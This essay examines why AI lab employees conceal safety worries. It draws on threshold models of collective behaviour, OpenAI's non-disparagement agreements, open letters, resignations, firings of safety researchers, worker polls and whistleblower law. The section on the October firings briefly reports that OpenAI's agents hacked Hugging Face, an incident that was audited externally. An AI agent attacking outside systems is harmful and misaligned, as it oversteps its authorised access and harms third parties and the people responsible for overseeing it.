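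If something similar happens at AI companies, employees could be much more worried than they sound, and each could think the others are calm. But at a lab where many people expect a catastrophe, an engineer who finds the idea silly may pretend to agree. Lunch conversations could therefore understate employees' worry at one company and overstate it at another.

### The threshold model

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how little it can take to keep a group quiet. His main example was a riot, but the reasoning also applies to criticizing an employer. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before that person will.

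Suppose 100 employees all think their company is moving too fast, and each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must speak up before they will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with a threshold of 1. Those two prompt the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but the other 99 stay silent. Two of them are waiting for two others to speak first, and the rest are waiting for more than two. A journalist would think the first company was full of worried people and the second had one crank, even though employees at both hold the same beliefs.

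A label such as "doomer" could raise people's thresholds, meaning the number of colleagues who must speak up before they will, because the first few people to speak are the easiest to dismiss with it. If it raised every threshold in the original group by one, the lowest would go from 0 to 1 and nobody would speak.

A joint statement could lower thresholds, because someone who signs with many others is less conspicuous and a mildly worded text is easier to defend to a sceptical friend. In the group where only one person spoke, lowering everyone else's threshold by one would get all 100 talking again. Signing together can help even if no threshold changes. The two people who are each waiting for two others could sign at the same moment as the first, so that each has two others signing with them. Three signatures would be enough for the next person, and the rest would follow.

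Granovetter's example is unusually fragile because exactly one person holds each threshold, but a smoother spread of thresholds can also produce sudden changes. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 13, so that about two thirds lie between 12 and 38. Two or three people speak without waiting, and nearly everyone else eventually joins them. If a label adds two to everybody's threshold, only three or four people speak.

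These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured such thresholds at an AI company. People care about who has spoken as well as how many have, and a chief scientist presumably influences them more than an intern does.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented pressure to stay silent at a frontier lab came from exit contracts. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, refused to sign when he left that year. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, says he risked about $2 million, 85% of his family's net worth.

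*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, and the company said it would release most former employees from the promise. The agreements had bound more than 500 people, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites.

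Kokotajlo evidently did not mind being known as someone who worries about AI. Other former employees may not have minded either, but outsiders could not tell, because the agreement kept those employees quiet whatever they thought about labels.

In June 2024, soon after OpenAI's retreat, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to drop bans on criticism, create an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, accept open criticism, and avoid punishing employees who go public after other channels have failed.

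Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names. Six had already left the company in question, and the seventh, Neel Nanda, worked for Google DeepMind. Those still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. This pattern fits fear of losing a job better than fear of a label, because leaving a company removes the first risk but not the risk of a bad reputation. However, a label may also hurt less after leaving if the next employer is a safety organisation where everyone shares the worry.

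### Named and anonymous whistleblowers

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and has published accounts of 22, six of which name the person. Of those six people, only Kokotajlo raised the kind of concern that gets people called doomers. Frances Haugen released internal Facebook documents about harm to users. Jack Poulson left Google over a censored search engine for China. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, Shane Jones warned about violent and sexual pictures from Microsoft's image generator, and Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on AI ethics.

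These cases show that speaking up at a technology company can harm the person who does it, even when nobody mentions extinction. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but still has no job. Others did better. Three of the six founded organisations, and one still works for the company they criticised. All six tried internal channels first, and AIWI says every case led to some change at the company. But AIWI chose cases with a public record, which probably leaves out many people whose complaints had no effect.

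The 16 anonymous reports reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut testing of its main models from months to days. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate its accounts.

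Anonymity protects people from being ridiculed, fired or sued, so its popularity doesn't show which risk they fear most. One of the 16 cases gives employees a concrete reason to fear for their jobs. OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read employees' Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out who had seen information that later appeared in the press.

A company can also keep its researchers quiet by refusing to publish their papers. AIWI's anonymous cases include a claim that OpenAI suppressed internal research on AI's economic harms. Miles Brundage, who led the company's work on preparing for AGI, gave its publication rules as one reason for leaving in October 2024. He thought some restrictions were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's, but said they had become too much.

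A reviewer might well reject a paper because it would make the company sound like doomers, and the label would then affect research through a company rule. Neither account shows this happening. The disputed economic research concerned harms unrelated to extinction, and a company about to sell shares to the public has many other reasons to avoid bad news.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest public statement by lab employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026, and 1,171 people signed it. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" in automated AI development. The signatories argued that companies may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

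The statement did not ask for a pause or mention extinction. Someone could sign it and still think that AI development should go ahead at full speed for now, as long as there was a way to slow or stop it. The wording probably appealed to people who would never call themselves doomers.

Its signatories also included many of the people whom an employee might want to impress, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta AI's chief scientist. An Anthropic employee had little reason to fear for their career over a text that their chief executive had signed.

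John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The people in Kuran's account of 1989 lacked common knowledge of their opinions, because each knew their own but not their neighbours'.

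Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", meaning a point at which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. A few people may have felt free to write such things because more than a thousand colleagues had also signed.

The difference between the 13 names on the 2024 letter and the 1,171 on this statement doesn't show that employees had become less afraid to speak up. The letter asked employers to give up power over their staff, whereas the statement asked a government for help, with the employers' approval. AI had also become much more capable in the two years between them, so more employees may have been worried about it.

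OpenAI employed 394 of the 1,171 signers. The company already had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so at most about one in eight signed. The others may have disagreed with the statement, never received it, or agreed and kept quiet, and no one can tell from the number of signatures how many belong in each group.

### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed

When Jacob Coxon resigned two months later, he wrote in a post that senior people soften their language in the press, which came close to accusing them of preference falsification. He also said he heard "the same people express fear". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post.

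Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was in a good position to hear such conversations. But he did not name the people he heard from, so readers cannot check what they told him. He also had less to gain than most critics of his former employer. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that it would.

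In the same interview, Coxon said "The word doom is kind of silly" and pointed out that serious industry leaders had spoken publicly about possible extinction. He had just warned the world about extinction himself, but he still wanted some distance from the doomers' vocabulary. He may have feared that "doom" would make him easier to dismiss, or he may just dislike the word.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him within an hour and a half. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

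About three hours later, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger's post that he had no figure for literal extinction but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current "frankly terrifying pace". Later that day Anna Wang, an Anthropic employee who used to work at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, said he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

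This looks much like Granovetter's model, with each speaker making it easier for the next. It also suggests that contracts were not what had kept these people quiet. Hubinger and Wang had the same employer, the same shares and presumably the same agreements as the day before, but now a colleague had spoken and millions of people were reading.

That argument works only if they had been quiet before, and some had not. Hubinger has written about the dangers of AI for years, and for people like him what changed was the size of the audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". An employee at Anthropic who said 10% in September was more optimistic than that, although the two men were not estimating quite the same thing.

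Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered requests for comment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, reports that Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei also published a plan to keep building. He believes that an extra year or two for alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk" of a disaster, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). If an Anthropic employee hides an estimate of 10%, Amodei is therefore probably not the person they are hiding it from.

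Outside the company, many people treated Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or a way to advertise Anthropic shortly before its shares went on sale. Someone at a lab who talks about extinction can look like a doomer to accelerationists and like a salesman to everyone else, and an executive might soften their words to avoid either label.

Executives might also speak differently in public and in private to avoid being misunderstood. Axios observes that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while the public hears it like a warning that one flight in ten will crash. An executive who says "serious risks" on television and "10%" to a colleague may believe the same thing both times.

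### Climate scientists and drama

Climate scientists are a useful comparison because most of them have no shares to lose and have not agreed with an oil company to keep quiet. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies that compared earlier projections with what happened. They found that scientists had underestimated at least some important features of global warming more often than overestimated them, even though sceptics regularly accused them of alarmism.

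The paper suggests that the scientists' norms were partly responsible. Scientists admire restraint, moderation and a lack of emotion, so a dramatic result looks less scientific than a dull one, and colleagues doubt it more. The paper's examples include predictions about ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

If that is right, worry about seeming alarmist can affect what experts say even when no employer threatens them, and alignment researchers with academic training may have picked up the same habits. But it is easier to show that the projections were wrong than to show why. A forecast can also be cautious because data are missing, or because a committee publishes only what all its members accept.

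Two differences further weaken the comparison with climate scientists. Projections of sea level rise can eventually be checked against measurements, but nobody can check whether a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction was too low. AI companies also profit when people think their products are powerful, which gives their executives a reason to exaggerate. Climate scientists never had that incentive.

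### The October firings

Three weeks after Coxon's resignation, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of how its agents came to hack Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

OpenAI said the safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company also denies that the firings were related to the researchers' raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports.

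All three deny misconduct. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) quotes a public post in which Korbak said the company had cited the way he communicated with METR. He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email, but that the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the firings to METR.

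In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the affair had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now end a career, everyone had to guess what was allowed. The letter doesn't quote any employee who admits to being afraid, and the three have an obvious interest in the matter, but fear would be reasonable whichever side is right about the facts.

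The fear would be about jobs and rules. Neither side mentions doomers, and the views of all three were already on record when OpenAI hired them. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the letter credits her with coining the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular.

The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but this did not happen. In November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR as one of four outside groups whose staff would work inside OpenAI.

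### Asking employees why they keep quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a late October 2026 poll by Movchan, a marketing agency. Of the AI workers questioned, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% mentioned losing shares.

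"AI workers" could include almost anyone in the industry, and a marketing agency is unlikely to have a list of frontier lab employees to draw a fair sample from. The question also combined safety with capability and accuracy, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count towards the 82%.

Even a perfect sample would leave the role of labels unclear, because a company might blacklist someone as a doomer, as a leaker, or as someone who slows work down. The nearly equal figures for blacklisting and shares suggest at most that reputation and money both matter.

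AIWI is running a more promising survey with Coventry University but has not published results. It is still inviting employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take part, and promises a report. The questions cover barriers to speaking up and how companies deal with concerns. Answers are anonymous, so the survey includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer, to catch impostors. People with a grievance will probably be keener to respond, so the reasons respondents give may be more informative than the share who report a problem.

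### What the law protects

Employees who stay silent for fear of being fired might speak up if the law made it harder to fire them. Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a crime or other violation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws did not help the people behind the 2024 letter, because the dangers they feared were not illegal.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update people on the reports they make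 through it.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably not qualify. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to posts on X, conversations with journalists or messages to an outside group such as METR.

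An employee must also show that the report contributed to the punishment. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such cases. SB 53 helps by shifting the burden of proof. Once the employee shows that the report played a part, the company must prove that it would have acted anyway.

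OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy describes how to report a problem inside the company, including through an anonymous hotline, and prohibits retaliation against people who do so in good faith. It also confirms that confidentiality agreements don't stop anyone from going to a government agency. But the policy was evidently unclear about outside safety groups, since Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with them.

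Congress has been considering an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would extend similar protection nationwide. Such laws cannot stop colleagues from calling someone a doomer, and supporting one can draw the kind of criticism associated with that label. The Decoder reports that David Sacks accused Anthropic of undermining start-ups with exaggerated warnings, and that the criticism centred on the company's support for SB 53.

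### Telling reputation from contracts

The effect of contracts is easier to measure than that of labels because contracts change on known dates. Researchers could count how many former employees publicly criticise a lab in the year before and the year after it releases them from a ban on doing so, and compare the change with that at a lab whose terms stayed the same. A jump at only the first lab would suggest that the ban had kept people quiet. OpenAI's decision to drop its ban in 2024 is an imperfect case because the press coverage that forced it also made criticism of the company more respectable. Agreements that expire on a fixed date without publicity would provide a better test.

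The replies to Coxon offer a way to test whether concern for reputation had kept employees quiet, since their contracts had not changed. Someone could collect everything those employees had written publicly about extinction before September 2026. If most had never mentioned it, they were probably waiting for others to speak up too, but if most had been raising it for years, reputation had not silenced them and the public had not been paying attention.

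A survey experiment could compare several possible causes of silence about safety concerns. Lab employees would read about an imaginary colleague who thinks a new model is unsafe, then say whether they would speak up in that person's place. In the basic version, the colleague has unvested shares and has signed a ban on criticism. A second version removes the ban, a third guarantees the shares, and a fourth keeps the basic version's conditions but adds that two respected researchers have already raised the same concern. If 40% would speak up in the basic version, about 170 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. A fifth version could add to the basic version only that a manager joked about doomers at the last meeting, to test whether the word itself discourages people from speaking up.
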